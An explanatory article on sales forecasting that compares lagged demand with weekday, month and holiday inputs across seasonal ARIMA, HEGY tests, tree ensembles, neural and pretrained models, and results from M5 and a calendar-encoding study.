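A Saturday flag adds little to a forecast based on past sales, because those sales already contain the weekday pattern. Suppose the manager fits a regression with a single input, sales seven days earlier. If the scatter follows a bell curve, least squares gives this lag a weight of about 0.84 and an intercept of 17. The forecast for a typical Saturday is 17 + 0.84 × 150, or about 143 units. A Saturday flag could add the missing 7 units. In a regression without the lag, it would have to add all 43 units by which Saturday exceeds an average day. If she replaces the lag with the average of the last four same weekdays, the gap shrinks to 2 units.

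In the seasonal ARIMA model above it has nothing to contribute, because weekly differences cancel weekday columns just as yearly differences cancel month dummies.

Lagged demand doesn't make calendar variables fully redundant. If the weekly pattern is constant, least squares will shift weight from the lag to the weekday columns, whose coefficients average over the whole record. The yearly pattern is harder to estimate because the shop's records contain only one complete December. A one-year lag copies the random variation of a single day, and there aren't enough years to average it out.

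### Fixed or evolving seasonality

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to treat seasonal patterns as fixed or drifting. Franses (1991), in *Seasonality, non-stationarity and the forecasting of monthly time series*, framed this as a choice between two models of monthly data. One uses month-to-month changes plus a dummy variable for each month. The other also takes the difference from the same month a year earlier, which lets the pattern drift.

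The second assumption is strong. Its simplest form is the seasonal random walk, y_t = y_{t−S} + random change, where S is the number of seasons in the cycle. Ghysels, Osborn and Rodrigues (1999), in *Seasonal Nonstationarity and Near-Nonstationarity*, point out that each season then follows its own separate random walk, so that "summer may become winter". Suppose the shop's Saturday and Monday sales each change by a random amount every week, with a standard deviation of 10 units. After a year there is about a 31% chance that Monday outsells Saturday, which few shopkeepers would believe.

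But dummy variables can fit well even when the seasonal pattern isn't fixed. Ghysels and colleagues show that a regression on seasonal dummies tends to have a high R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, even if the data come from a seasonal random walk. The 92% in the Australian beer example therefore doesn't prove that the pattern there is fixed.

Hylleberg, Engle and colleagues (1988), in *Seasonal, Integration and Cointegration*, published as a journal article in 1990, proposed a test that economists know as HEGY, after the four authors' initials. It looks for seasonal unit roots, which means that a shock to the seasonal pattern never fades. For quarterly data, the forecaster regresses the change since the same quarter last year on quarterly dummies, a trend, recent changes and three combinations of past values:

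- the sum of the last four quarters, which has no seasonal pattern
- −y_t + y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + y_{t−3}, which isolates a pattern that repeats every half-year
- −y_t + y_{t−2}, which isolates a pattern that repeats once a year

If the weight on the half-yearly combination is zero, changes in that pattern do not tend to reverse, and the data have a unit root at that frequency. The once-a-year combination enters at two lags, and both weights must be zero for a unit root there. If all the weights are zero, the forecaster should use yearly differences. If only the first weight, on the long-run level, is zero, first differences and fixed dummies are enough.

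Rubia Serrano's *Testing for weekly seasonal unit roots in daily electricity demand* (2001) extended the test to the weekly cycle, which matters more for daily demand. It found evidence of unit roots in the daily series from the Australian state of Victoria but not in those from Spain and Argentina, so routine weekly differencing could be the wrong model for Spain and Argentina. *Seasonal unit roots and forecasts of two-digit European industrial production* (1999) also favours ordinary first differences for most of its monthly series from Germany, France and Britain, even though seasonal effects typically account for 80% or more of the variation in monthly growth.

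The HEGY test assumes that the unit roots exist and rejects them only on strong evidence, so short or noisy data tend to favour a drifting seasonal pattern. Canova and Hansen's 1995 test assumes a stable pattern instead. *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework* (2025) applied it to Nordic electricity prices and rejected a stable weekly pattern in all but the first four delivery periods. *Bootstrap Seasonal Unit Root Test under Periodic Variation* (2016) adds that forecasters can't apply the standard HEGY test directly to several roots at once if demand behaves differently from one season to the next.

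A more practical difficulty is that a single break looks like constant drift. If a new law lets shops open on Sundays, Sunday sales jump once and then stay at the new level, but the HEGY test is likely to indicate a unit root. Paap, Franses and Hoek (1997), in *Mean shifts, unit roots and forecasting seasonal time series*, studied quarterly consumption in Sweden, Britain and the United States, and the test could not reject a unit root at any frequency in any of the three. They compared a model in yearly differences with one whose fixed quarterly effects could change once. The differenced model's mean squared error one quarter ahead was 17% higher in Britain and 24% higher in the United States, but 39% lower in Sweden.

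They also simulated thousands of series, each 136 quarters long. When the seasonal pattern had shifted once, the model with a shift beat the one chosen by the HEGY test in 80% to 95% of cases. When the series had seasonal unit roots, the HEGY choice won in about 70% of cases for forecasts up to a year ahead. Choosing the wrong model therefore tends to make forecasts less accurate in either case. A model with one past shift also cannot predict the next one.

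Shifts in the seasonal pattern favour reading seasonality from past demand. Clements and Hendry (1997), in *An empirical study of seasonal unit roots in forecasting*, found that imposing unit roots can partly protect a sequence of rolling forecasts from such shifts. A model in differences may describe the data badly and still recover sooner, because each new forecast starts from the latest season.

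In the seasonal ARIMA equation, a Θ of 0 gives last week's surprise its full weight, while a Θ of 1 cancels the weekly difference and leaves a fixed pattern. Values in between let the pattern drift slowly, as a small γ does in exponential smoothing. For a shop with two years of stable Saturdays, Θ would probably be close to 1. In *Seasonality in dynamic regression models*, Harvey and Scott (1994) argue that regressions on past values alone are unlikely to handle slowly changing seasonality well, and prefer to estimate the seasonal pattern as a separate component.

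### How a holiday returns in later forecasts

Holidays cause this approach much more trouble. The seasonal naive forecast of 120 units for Christmas Day is 100 too high, as before, and an average of past Fridays does no better. The day's 20 sales then enter the records and lower the forecasts for ordinary days. Here are the forecasts if the manager updates them every Sunday for the coming Friday:

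| Friday | Actual sales | Seasonal naive | Average of last four Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 January | 20 | 20 | 95 |
| 8 January | 120 | 20 | 70 |
| 15 January | 120 | 120 | 70 |
| 22 January | 120 | 120 | 70 |
| 29 January | 120 | 120 | 95 |
| 5 February | 120 | 120 | 120 |

On 3 January, the last four Fridays are 11, 18 and 25 December and 1 January, so the forecast for the ordinary Friday 8 January is (120 + 120 + 20 + 20)/4 = 70. If the manager orders 70 units, she runs out. The seasonal naive forecast is worse for 8 January but correct a week later. It is also right for 1 January, but only because one holiday fell exactly a week after another.

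With exponential smoothing, an unusual day also worsens the forecasts for other weekdays. Goodwin warns that one unusual value is likely to distort the estimates of level, trend and seasonal pattern. With the settings above, Christmas Day lowers the level by 10 units and Friday's seasonal value by 20. The forecast for Saturday 26 December drops from 150 to 140, although nothing about Saturdays has changed.

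The repair is a second flag that marks whether the lagged day was a holiday. Let H be 1 on a public holiday and 0 otherwise:

forecast = sales 7 days earlier − 100 · (H today − H 7 days earlier)

25 December: 120 − 100 · (1 − 0) = 20

1 January: 20 − 100 · (1 − 1) = 20

8 January: 20 − 100 · (0 − 1) = 120

A flag for today's holiday alone would correct the forecast for Christmas Day but leave the forecast for 8 January at 20. A seasonal ARIMA model with a holiday column includes the second flag automatically, because it takes weekly differences of both the column and sales. For the four-week average, the manager can add 25 units for each holiday among the four Fridays, which raises the forecast from 70 to 120, or she can average the last four ordinary Fridays instead. Like the holiday weight in the additive regression, the adjustment of 100 units is right only for Fridays.

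All of these repairs need a holiday list. A filter that removes unusual values could clean up past demand data without one, but it would not lower the forecast for the next Christmas.

### Choosing which past day to copy

Forecasters who rely on past demand reply that last Friday was the wrong day to copy. Arora and Taylor (2018) developed this idea for French electricity demand in *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days*. They also leave out weather, arguing that it changes smoothly over a few hours and that the latest load figures already reflect its effect.

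They fitted the models to half-hourly loads from 2001 to 2008 and forecast every half-hour of 2009, up to a day ahead. That year had 24 special days, counting public holidays, bridge days and most of the days around Christmas. The basic model is a SARMA, a seasonal ARIMA without the differencing, with daily, weekly and yearly cycles. On normal days the yearly lag is 52 weeks, or 53 around the clock changes. On special days a rule sets the lag, and the model uses separate parameters.

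The rule sorts special days into seven categories, such as weekday holidays, weekend holidays and bridge days after a holiday. It then picks the most recent day of the same category at a similar time of year. Friday 22 May 2009, the day after Ascension Day, is matched to Friday 18 May 2007, 735 days earlier. Where no good match existed, the researchers chose a substitute, such as the Friday after Bastille Day in 2005 for the Monday before Bastille Day in 2009. In the shop, Friday 25 December 2026 would be matched to Thursday 25 December 2025, and the forecast would be 20.

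These are the average percentage errors on the special days:

| Method | 1–3 hours ahead | 22–24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SARMA with the rule | 0.53 | 3.22 |
| SARMA with special-day flags | 1.12 | 7.08 |
| SARMA, special days ignored | 1.13 | 7.29 |
| Copy of the same holiday, weekday or weekend matched | 10.09 | 10.25 |
| Copy of the latest Sunday | 11.66 | 11.71 |

The rule cut the error by more than half, while flags hardly helped. The rule-based model was also the most accurate over all days of the year, partly because a model that ignores special days makes large errors on the normal days around them. Copying the load from the same holiday in an earlier year gave errors of about 10%, and the gain came from combining that day's load with the latest load. Over the whole year, however, the rule made almost no difference to the accuracy of exponential smoothing or a neural network.

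The flags in this comparison were fairly crude. Arora and Taylor flagged a half-hour only if load at that time on the same special day a year earlier had differed from normal by at least 10%, so nine of the 24 special days, including Easter Monday, had no flag. All flagged days also shared the same weights, while the rule gave each day its own past example. A richer regression, with separate holiday curves like those of Zimmermann and Ziel, might have done much better. The test also covers only one country and one year, and forecasts no more than a day ahead, when recent load is most useful. In call-centre data, a plain weekly average has even done best on special days.

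Arora and Taylor's model has no holiday column, but it still depends on the calendar. Its rule for choosing which past day the forecast starts from requires knowing which dates are holidays, which weekday each falls on, and whether it leaves a single working day before the weekend. A regression uses the same facts to add or subtract an amount.

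## The case for giving the calendar to a model trained on many series

Arora and Taylor had to write a rule that matched each French special day with a similar day in the past. Forecasters who favour pooled models, which learn from many series at once, think the data can replace such rules. A single product goes through Christmas only once a year, so its own records contain little evidence about Christmas. But a retailer with 3,000 products in each of ten shops has 30,000 sales figures for every Christmas Day. A flexible model can learn from these figures that the same holiday affects bread and batteries differently, or that a holiday reduces sales more on a Saturday than on a Monday, even if nobody specified these effects.

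Salinas and colleagues write that data from related series let forecasters fit more complex models without overfitting (fitting the noise in past data) and save them much of the manual work of choosing inputs. A model trained on many series can also forecast December demand for a new product that has no December sales history, because it can apply what it learned from older products.

This argument is stronger for learning how products differ than for learning the effect of the holiday itself. All 30,000 figures for Christmas 2025 come from the same Thursday, with the same weather and the same state of the economy. They show in detail which products sell less on Christmas Day, but not how a Friday Christmas differs from a Thursday one. To learn that, the model needs data from more years, other holidays or shops in other countries.

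### Decision trees

Many pooled models consist of decision trees. A tree sorts rows with a sequence of yes/no questions about the input columns and gives all rows in the same final group, called a leaf, the same forecast. The training table has one row for each series and day. Suppose the example shop, A, belongs to a chain, and shop B sells twice as much every day:

| Shop | Date | Weekday | Month | Holiday | Sales 28 days earlier | Sales |
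|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 December 2025 | Thursday | 12 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 25 December 2025 | Thursday | 12 | 1 | 200 | 40 |
| A | 5 December 2026 | Saturday | 12 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| B | 5 December 2026 | Saturday | 12 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| A | 25 December 2026 | Friday | 12 | 1 | 120 | |

The lag indicates how much each shop usually sells, and the calendar columns describe the day to forecast. The forecaster can divide each shop's sales by its daily average, 107 units for A and 214 for B, so that both shops can share a leaf. Both then sell 0.19 times their daily average on a holiday and 1.4 times on a Saturday.

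In units, this tree fits shop A exactly:

- Saturday: 20 on a holiday, otherwise 150
- any other day: 20 on a holiday, otherwise 80 on Sunday, 120 on Friday and 100 on Monday to Thursday

The tree splits on the weekday and then on the holiday, which creates an interaction: the effect of one input depends on another. A holiday lowers the forecast by 130 units on a Saturday, 100 on a Friday and 60 on a Sunday. The additive regression had a single holiday weight for all three days. To match the tree, the forecaster would have to add columns that multiply the holiday flag by the weekday flags. The tree-building program finds the interaction by trying many possible splits and keeping the one that reduces the errors most.

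Gradient boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. To limit the influence of noise, the program adds only a fraction of each new tree. If that fraction is a tenth, an error of 50 units falls to 45 after one tree, 40.5 after two and less than 1 after 40 trees. If every tree had only one split, their sum would contain no interactions between inputs.

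Pooling many series lets a model learn calendar interactions that are rare in any one series. LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, requires at least 20 rows in each leaf by default. If a shop has recorded only two public holidays on a Saturday, the program can't give them a separate leaf. With 1,000 such series there are 2,000 of these rows, although they still come from only two dates.

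Trees can't continue a trend. Suppose another shop sold 80 units on ordinary Mondays in 2024, 90 in 2025 and 100 in 2026. A straight line through these figures gives 110 for 2027. A tree with a year column can only separate years in the training data, for example by splitting them into those up to 2025 and those after. Every such split puts 2027 in the same group as 2026, so the tree forecasts 100. Lags help because they contain the latest level of sales, but a leaf never forecasts more than the highest value in training. Forecasters therefore often model the trend separately or, as above, forecast sales relative to a recent average.

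### Forecasting one day at a time or all days directly

The table uses sales from 28 days earlier, which the manager knows for the whole horizon. A recursive model uses shorter lags by forecasting one day at a time and filling the gaps with its own earlier forecasts. With a seven-day lag, its forecast for 1 January 2027 uses its own forecast for 25 December. At every step, the model also uses the calendar values for the day it is forecasting.

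A direct model forecasts each day from what the manager knows on 6 December. For 1 January it uses the 120 units sold on 4 December and the weekday, month and holiday flag of 1 January. A mistake in the Christmas forecast spreads to New Year's Day in the recursive model but not in the direct one. However, a direct model with only a 28-day lag forecasts Monday 7 December from sales on 9 November and leaves out the past four weeks. Some forecasters therefore train a separate model for each week of the horizon, so that the first week's model can use seven-day lags.

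Recursive forecasting also needs future values for every input except the target, as Lim, Arık and colleagues point out in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019). Calendar columns meet this condition, unlike footfall.

### Two early neural networks

DeepAR, the 2017 network of Salinas and colleagues at Amazon, is recursive. It keeps a summary of the series so far, called the state, and updates it every day:

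state on day t = h(state on day t−1, sales on day t−1, calendar columns of day t)

The function h is a neural network with the same weights for all series. The state determines a probability distribution for sales on day t, and the network feeds samples from that distribution back in. For 25 December, it combines a sampled figure for the 24th with the calendar columns of the 25th. Those columns enter the state only on the 25th, so they can't affect the forecast for 18 December. To forecast a rush before Christmas, the network needs a column that changes before the holiday, such as the week number or a countdown.

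DeepAR's only calendar inputs are the week number for weekly data, the month for monthly data, and the weekday and hour for hourly data. It also uses each product's age and category, but no holiday flags. Because sales differ by several orders of magnitude between products, it divides each series by one plus its average. On about 535,000 weekly series of Amazon sales, forecast a year ahead, its errors were on average 15% lower than those of the best earlier method. It also learned from the data, without anyone specifying the pattern, that sales become harder to predict in the last quarter of the year and easier again soon after.

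The Temporal Fusion Transformer of Lim and colleagues forecasts the whole horizon directly and has a separate path for known-future inputs:

forecast for day τ = f(past sales, other past inputs, known inputs up to day τ, fixed facts about the series)

For every day, the network gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. They depend on the values of all inputs on that day and on the fixed facts, such as the shop's location, so the holiday flag can have a large weight on 25 December and a very small one on an ordinary Tuesday, or a larger weight in one shop than another. Users can inspect the weights to see which inputs influenced a forecast. As the formula shows, the forecast for 18 December still doesn't use the flag for 25 December.

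Both networks are now mostly points of comparison for newer models. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026), for instance, includes the Temporal Fusion Transformer as an untuned reference.

### Learned vectors for weekdays and holidays

The Temporal Fusion Transformer represents categories such as weekdays with embeddings. An embedding is a lookup table with one row of numbers for each category. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network's other weights. Looking up a row gives the same result as multiplying seven 0/1 columns by a table of weights, and the row can describe a weekday with two or three numbers instead of seven. In the example shop, Monday to Thursday would probably get similar rows because their sales are the same.

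In *Short- and long-term forecasting of electricity prices using embedding of calendar information*, Wagner, Ramentol and colleagues (2020) used embeddings of the hour, weekday and month to forecast German electricity prices. They tried embedding lengths from 15% to 35% of the number of categories. About 25% worked best, or six numbers for the 24 hours, but the differences were small. A simple network with these embeddings had a lower average error than a recurrent network, the type that DeepAR uses. These results are for prices, and demand may follow the calendar differently.

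Holidays can have embeddings too, with one row for Christmas Day, another for Easter Monday, and so on. Pooling is especially useful here because the model learns the few numbers in the Christmas Day row from every product's sales on that day. But a holiday that a government has just introduced has no trained row, so the forecaster has to assign it to an existing category, such as "other holiday".

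The numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning, which makes such networks harder to check than a regression. Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, have a network estimate separate effects and then add them up. The forecaster ranks the inputs, for example weekday, promotion, holiday. The promotion effect may then depend on the weekday, and the holiday effect on both. For a Saturday holiday without a promotion, the shop's forecast would be:

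107 (level) + 43 (Saturday) − 130 (holiday on a Saturday) = 20

On three retail datasets, this method was about as accurate as the Temporal Fusion Transformer and clearly better than statistical methods. However, the ranking brings back some of the manual specification that pooled models were supposed to remove.

### A weekday as a number, as columns or as a point on a circle

Forecasters can also enter the weekday directly, in one of three common forms. Ordinal encoding numbers the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday). One-hot encoding uses a 0/1 column for each day. Cyclic encoding places day d on a circle with two columns:

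sin(2πd/7) and cos(2πd/7)

Placing the weekdays on a circle makes Sunday as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, whereas numbering them from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6 puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends of the scale.

The choice of weekday encoding matters most in a linear regression. If the days are numbered 0 to 6, the regression fits a straight line through the week and forecasts 111 units for Saturday and 114 for Sunday, but the shop sells 150 and 80. With one sine-cosine pair, it fits a single smooth wave and forecasts 121 and 109. Of the three encodings, only separate columns for the weekdays fit the pattern exactly.

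| | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | One straight line through the week | One split separates the weekend, two isolate Saturday | Has to bend a straight line into the weekly pattern |
| 0/1 columns | A separate effect for each day | One split isolates any day, the weekend takes two | A separate set of weights for each day |
| One sine-cosine pair | One smooth wave | A few splits on the two columns isolate any day | Can build sharper patterns from the two columns |

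Trees and neural networks can recover the weekly pattern from any of the three encodings, given enough data. DeepAR numbers the days in order and rescales the numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so Monday becomes −1.5 and Sunday +1.5.

Cyclic encoding needs both the sine and cosine columns. With months numbered 1 to 12, sin(2πm/12) is 0 in both June and December, so a model with only this column has to forecast the same sales for both months. If a shop sold 100 units a day in June and 150 in December, the forecast with the smallest squared error would be 125 for each. The cosine separates the two months because it is −1 in June and 1 in December. Dates have the same problem, since 25 December and 8 July have almost the same sine over the year. For weekdays, the sine alone is enough to give seven different values, but with Monday numbered 0 the cosine is −0.22 on both Wednesday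 and Saturday, so a model with only the cosine would have to give both days the same forecast.

*From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem with encoding the position in a cycle by its sine alone. The paper tested whether TabPFN-TS, a pretrained forecasting model, could continue waves that repeat between 1 and 24 times per cycle. Given only the sine, the model reproduced the waves that repeat an odd number of times and failed on the rest. A wave that repeats an even number of times has opposite values at two moments with the same sine, so the model can't distinguish those moments from its input. Given both the sine and the cosine, the model reproduced all the waves, though less accurately at higher frequencies.

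### How pretrained models use the calendar

TabPFN-TS takes a table much like the manager's, with only the sales figures for the horizon missing. The model behind it, TabPFN-v2, learned from millions of artificial tables by predicting the missing values in each from its complete rows. Hoo and colleagues give the model a running index (0, 1, 2 and so on), the year, and eight sine-cosine pairs that range from the second of the minute to the month of the year. They also detect the strongest cycles in the past data and add a pair for each. The user can append columns with known future values, such as a holiday flag.

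TabPFN-TS uses no lags. With them, it would have to forecast step by step, which is much slower than filling in all 28 missing figures at once. The researchers' tests suggest that it works mainly by finding past rows at a similar point in each cycle. Like a decision tree, it therefore can't continue a trend beyond the range of past sales. It also processes each series separately, so it doesn't use one product's Christmas figures to forecast another's.

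Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), can share calendar effects across series. It uses attention, which combines pieces of data in a weighted average and calculates the weights from the data themselves. Sales, weekday and holiday are separate series, and the model cuts each into patches of consecutive values. The patches that cover the forecast horizon are blank for sales and filled in for the calendar. An extra 0/1 series marks which values are available, so the model can distinguish inputs known in advance from those known only for the past.

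The model then alternates between layers of time attention, which combine patches from different periods of the same series, and layers of group attention, which combine patches from the same period across related series. The holiday flag for 25 December can therefore influence the forecast for 18 December, even without a countdown column. The model forecasts all days at once instead of feeding its forecasts back in. A group can also contain several products, so a product with a short history can benefit from the others.

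Chronos-2 converts text categories such as "Saturday" into numbers. When it forecasts a single series, it applies target encoding, which replaces each category with a number based on that category's past sales. The shop's weekday column would contain roughly 150 on every Saturday and 80 on every Sunday, including future ones, so it is already a rough forecast. When the model forecasts several series together, it gives each category an arbitrary whole number instead.

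The t0 model of Meyer and colleagues also alternates between attention over time and attention across series. Its patches cover 32 steps, so the manager's 28 days fit into one. Patches of past sales use only earlier patches, while known-future covariates exchange information in both directions over the whole period. Information passes from the covariates to sales but never back, for the same reason as in Timestral. The model doesn't need dates, but unless the user supplies weekday and holiday columns, it has to infer the weekly pattern from past sales.

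t0 was trained partly on artificial series with closures, sudden peaks and effects that began before their cause. These series also included decoy covariates that had no effect, and the training was meant to teach the model to infer from past data whether a covariate matters. Meyer and colleagues tested how closely t0 follows the timing of covariates when forecasting German electricity prices. They shifted two covariates, the forecasts of electricity load and of wind and solar power, and a shift of 16 hours roughly doubled the error. A calendar with dates in the wrong time zone could cause similar trouble.

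### The M5 competition of 2020

The best-known test of pooled models in retail is the M5 competition, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. Walmart supplied daily sales of 3,049 products in ten American shops from January 2011 to June 2016, giving 30,490 series. Competitors forecast 28 days of sales for each series. They received prices and a calendar with the weekday, week number, month, year and special events, which were classed as sporting, cultural, national or religious. The calendar also marked the days on which shops in each state accepted SNAP food-assistance payments.

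*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), a review of earlier contests on the website that hosted M5, predicted that the method that won M5 would learn across series and that inputs such as prices and holidays would improve accuracy. Essentially all of the top 50 methods learned across series, and most of those with public designs used LightGBM. The winner, YeonJun Im, had an error 22.4% below that of the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each series. He trained 220 LightGBM models on data from individual shops, product categories and departments, and averaged six of them for each series. In his tests, recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable than direct ones, so he used both.

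The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, came closest to relying on the calendar alone. His trees used calendar columns and prices but no past sales. To capture the trend, he multiplied their forecasts by factors derived from a neural network that used only past sales. His method was the best of the top 50 at forecasting sales by state, category and department, but almost the worst for single products. An average of 43 recursive DeepAR-type networks came third.

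Pooling did not guarantee success. Of 5,507 teams, only 36% beat the seasonal naive forecast and 7.5% beat the best benchmark. On average, the top 50 methods had errors 40% lower than the benchmark's for total sales, but only 3% lower for single products. The competition scored forecasts at twelve levels, from total sales to one product in one shop, and gave each level the same weight. According to *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (2021), the overall score therefore depended mainly on the totals, which are easier to forecast.

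The clearest evidence on calendar data in M5 comes from two exponential smoothing benchmarks that weren't pooled, one of which also had information about promotions and special events. Makridakis and colleagues report that this information lowered the error by 5.7% on average, by 25.5% for total sales and by practically nothing for single products, whose sales are mostly noise. Nobody isolated the effect of the calendar in the pooled models. They differed from the benchmarks in inputs, flexibility and amount of tuning, so the 22.4% can't be credited to any one of these. M5's price, event and food-assistance columns improved or worsened the pretrained t0's forecasts of weekly and monthly sales by less than 2%.

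M5 also tested only part of the calendar, because its final test ran from 23 May to 19 June 2016. That period included Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA finals, but not Christmas. Even the top methods had larger errors at weekends, which suggests that they missed part of the weekly pattern.

Tree models trained on many products are still competitive. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared several types of model on M5 and three other public retail datasets. LightGBM performed similarly to a neural network that carries each product's state forward under the planned prices and promotions, and averaging their forecasts gave the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons. The study used pretrained models without tuning, so it may understate how accurate they can be.

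The same study also tested whether pooling helps with unfamiliar products. It kept a fifth of the products out of training and then gave the models only those products' recent sales. LightGBM's forecasts for them were as low as two-thirds of actual sales, probably because its trees had relied on the product label to learn how much each product sells. Without the label, LightGBM lost much less accuracy, but the neural network was still better on four of the five datasets. None of the products were completely new, so the test doesn't show how well a pooled model forecasts the first Christmas of a product with no past sales.

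## What weekday and month inputs add, and how their encoding changes the result

A researcher can measure what a calendar column adds by running the same model on the same data with and without it. The M5 results do not include this comparison for the pooled models. The comparison is easy with pretrained models, because they need no retraining when an input is removed. Four research groups have done it, and their results are relevant to an old disagreement about whether weekday and month columns help a model that already sees a long history of demand.

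Some forecasters expect no gain from calendar columns because past demand already contains the weekly pattern. Others expect a gain because a weekday column directly gives the forecast day's position in the week. Without it, the model first has to work out how long the cycle is and where the day falls in it. If the columns are redundant, they should matter only on days that break the weekly pattern, mainly holidays.

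### Seven ways to write the same calendar

In October 2026 Kreusel and colleagues tested this with four pretrained models: Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3, the recurrent network TiRex-2, and TabPFN-TS-3, a newer version of TabPFN-TS. Their nine hourly series cover road traffic in Madrid, subway and bus trips in New York, bike rentals in Washington, water use in Alicante, and electricity load in a German grid region and on three local German power lines. Every midnight for a year, each model forecast the next 24 hours from the previous 8,192 hours, or about 49 weeks.

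The researchers gave the models the hour, the weekday and a holiday marker in seven different forms. Three are the standard encodings (numbers, one-hot columns, and sine and cosine) with a 0/1 flag for holidays. The other four are target encodings, which use the average past demand for each label:

T(c) = (1 / n_c) · Σ y_t, summed over the n_c past periods t with label c

y_t is demand in period t, and c is a combination such as "Friday, 5 p.m.". For each forecast, the researchers recalculated the averages using only the 8,192 past hours.

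The four target encodings differ in how they treat holidays. Suppose the shop's last 49 weeks contain 49 ordinary Sundays and ten public holidays on other weekdays, one of them a Friday. The entries for Friday 25 December would then be:

| Encoding | Columns in the study | The shop's entry for 25 December |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, plus holiday flag | 3 | weekday 4, holiday 1 |
| One-hot, plus holiday flag | 32 | 1 under Friday, 1 under holiday |
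| Sine and cosine, plus holiday flag | 5 | −0.43 and −0.90, holiday 1 |
| Average, holidays counted as Sundays | 1 | 70 |
| Average, holidays as an eighth weekday | 1 | 20 |
| Average by weekday and holiday | 1 | 20 |
| Two averages, by weekday and by holiday | 2 | 118 and 20 |

The 70 comes from averaging Sundays and holidays together: (49 × 80 + 10 × 20) / 59. It is far too high for Christmas Day and 10 units too low for an ordinary Sunday. The average by weekday and holiday is right, but it depends on the single Friday holiday in the records. With two averages, the model has to learn that the 20 should override the 118.

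### Ordinary days

These are some of the MASE scores, averaged over the nine series:

| Model and type of day | No added columns | One-hot | Sine and cosine | Average, holidays as eighth weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, ordinary days | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.622 |
| TabPFN-TS-3, ordinary days | 0.773 | 0.736 | 0.740 | 0.679 |
| TiRex-2, ordinary days | 0.736 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.732 |
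| TimesFM-3, ordinary days | 0.602 | 0.604 | 0.601 | 0.614 |
| Chronos-2, holidays | 2.23 | 2.02 | 1.63 | 1.24 |
| TabPFN-TS-3, holidays | 2.82 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| TiRex-2, holidays | 2.16 | 2.26 | 2.22 | 1.26 |
| TimesFM-3, holidays | 2.12 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.06 |

On ordinary days, forecasters can mostly rely on past demand. TimesFM-3 is the most accurate of the four models, and no encoding improves it by more than about 0.1%. All four target encodings make it 2% to 5% worse. Chronos-2 improves by 2% with target encoding but gets 4% worse with one-hot columns, although both contain the same information.

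Correct information can make a forecast worse. A regression fits each column's weight to the shop's own sales, so with enough data a useless column gets a weight near zero. A pretrained model's weights are fixed before it receives the shop's data. It has to use the past 49 weeks to infer how each of the 32 columns relates to demand, and Kreusel and colleagues suspect that so many columns dilute the signal from past demand. Chronos-2's developers also used target encoding in training, so the model had already learned from inputs in that form.

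TabPFN-TS-3 is the exception, since all seven encodings improve it on both types of day. Target encoding reduces its ordinary-day error by 12%, even though the model already had the hour and the weekday. Kreusel and colleagues describe it as using time columns before any covariates, and the TabPFN-TS software can add such columns to every row, as in the example code from Prior Labs, the company behind it. The gain therefore probably comes from the form of the new column, which gives the average demand at the same hour and weekday. TabPFN-TS uses no lags, and this average is the closest it gets to one. That doesn't explain why the plain encodings also help, by 3% to 5%. Perhaps the holiday flag marks past holidays as unusual, so they no longer lower the forecasts for ordinary days.

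Fixed calendar effects do badly when used alone. One benchmark uses the average for each hour and weekday as the forecast, counting holidays as Sundays. On ordinary days its MASE is 1.088, worse than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.968, and all four pretrained models are far better than both. On holidays the average does better than the seasonal naive forecast, with a MASE of 1.54 against 2.94.

### Holidays

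Calendar columns reduced the holiday error in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and encoding, all except TiRex-2 with one-hot columns and TiRex-2 with sine and cosine. Chronos-2 does best with two averages, which cut its MASE from 2.23 to 1.23. TimesFM-3 has the lowest holiday error, 1.00, when holidays count as Sundays.

Each test year has only about 13 holidays, but they account for nearly three-quarters of Chronos-2's overall improvement with two averages. Even then, its error on a holiday is twice that on an ordinary day. The benefit also depends on the series. The average with an eighth weekday cuts TimesFM-3's holiday error from 3.22 to 0.95 for Madrid's traffic, but only from 0.95 to 0.66 for Alicante's water use, presumably because people use water at home on holidays too.

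Averages work better than flags on holidays for most of the models. A flag only marks the day as unusual, so the model has to find about a dozen earlier flagged days and work out demand at each hour. The average supplies that result in units of demand. The difference is small for TabPFN-TS-3, which is designed to find similar rows in a table.

Splitting holidays by weekday made the forecasts worse in all four models. Chronos-2's holiday MASE is 1.42 with separate averages for Monday holidays, Tuesday holidays and so on, compared with 1.24 when all holidays are treated as an eighth weekday. In 49 weeks a given weekday has perhaps one or two holidays, so each average reflects whatever was unusual about those days.

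A second run with only 2,048 hours of history, about 12 weeks, makes the shortage worse. With separate averages by weekday, TabPFN-TS-3 has a holiday error of 2.58, hardly better than its 2.61 without any added columns. Counting holidays as Sundays beats counting them as an eighth weekday in all four models, since every 12-week window contains 12 Sundays but possibly only one holiday. This works for traffic and electricity, where a holiday resembles a Sunday, but it would fail for the shop, which sells 80 units on a Sunday and 20 on a holiday.

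### How much the models rely on the columns

Kreusel and colleagues also measured how far each input moved the forecasts, using Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average change in the forecast when an input joins the others, over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. With only two inputs, past demand and the calendar, it is:

calendar's contribution = ½ · [f(calendar) − f(neither)] + ½ · [f(both) − f(past demand)]

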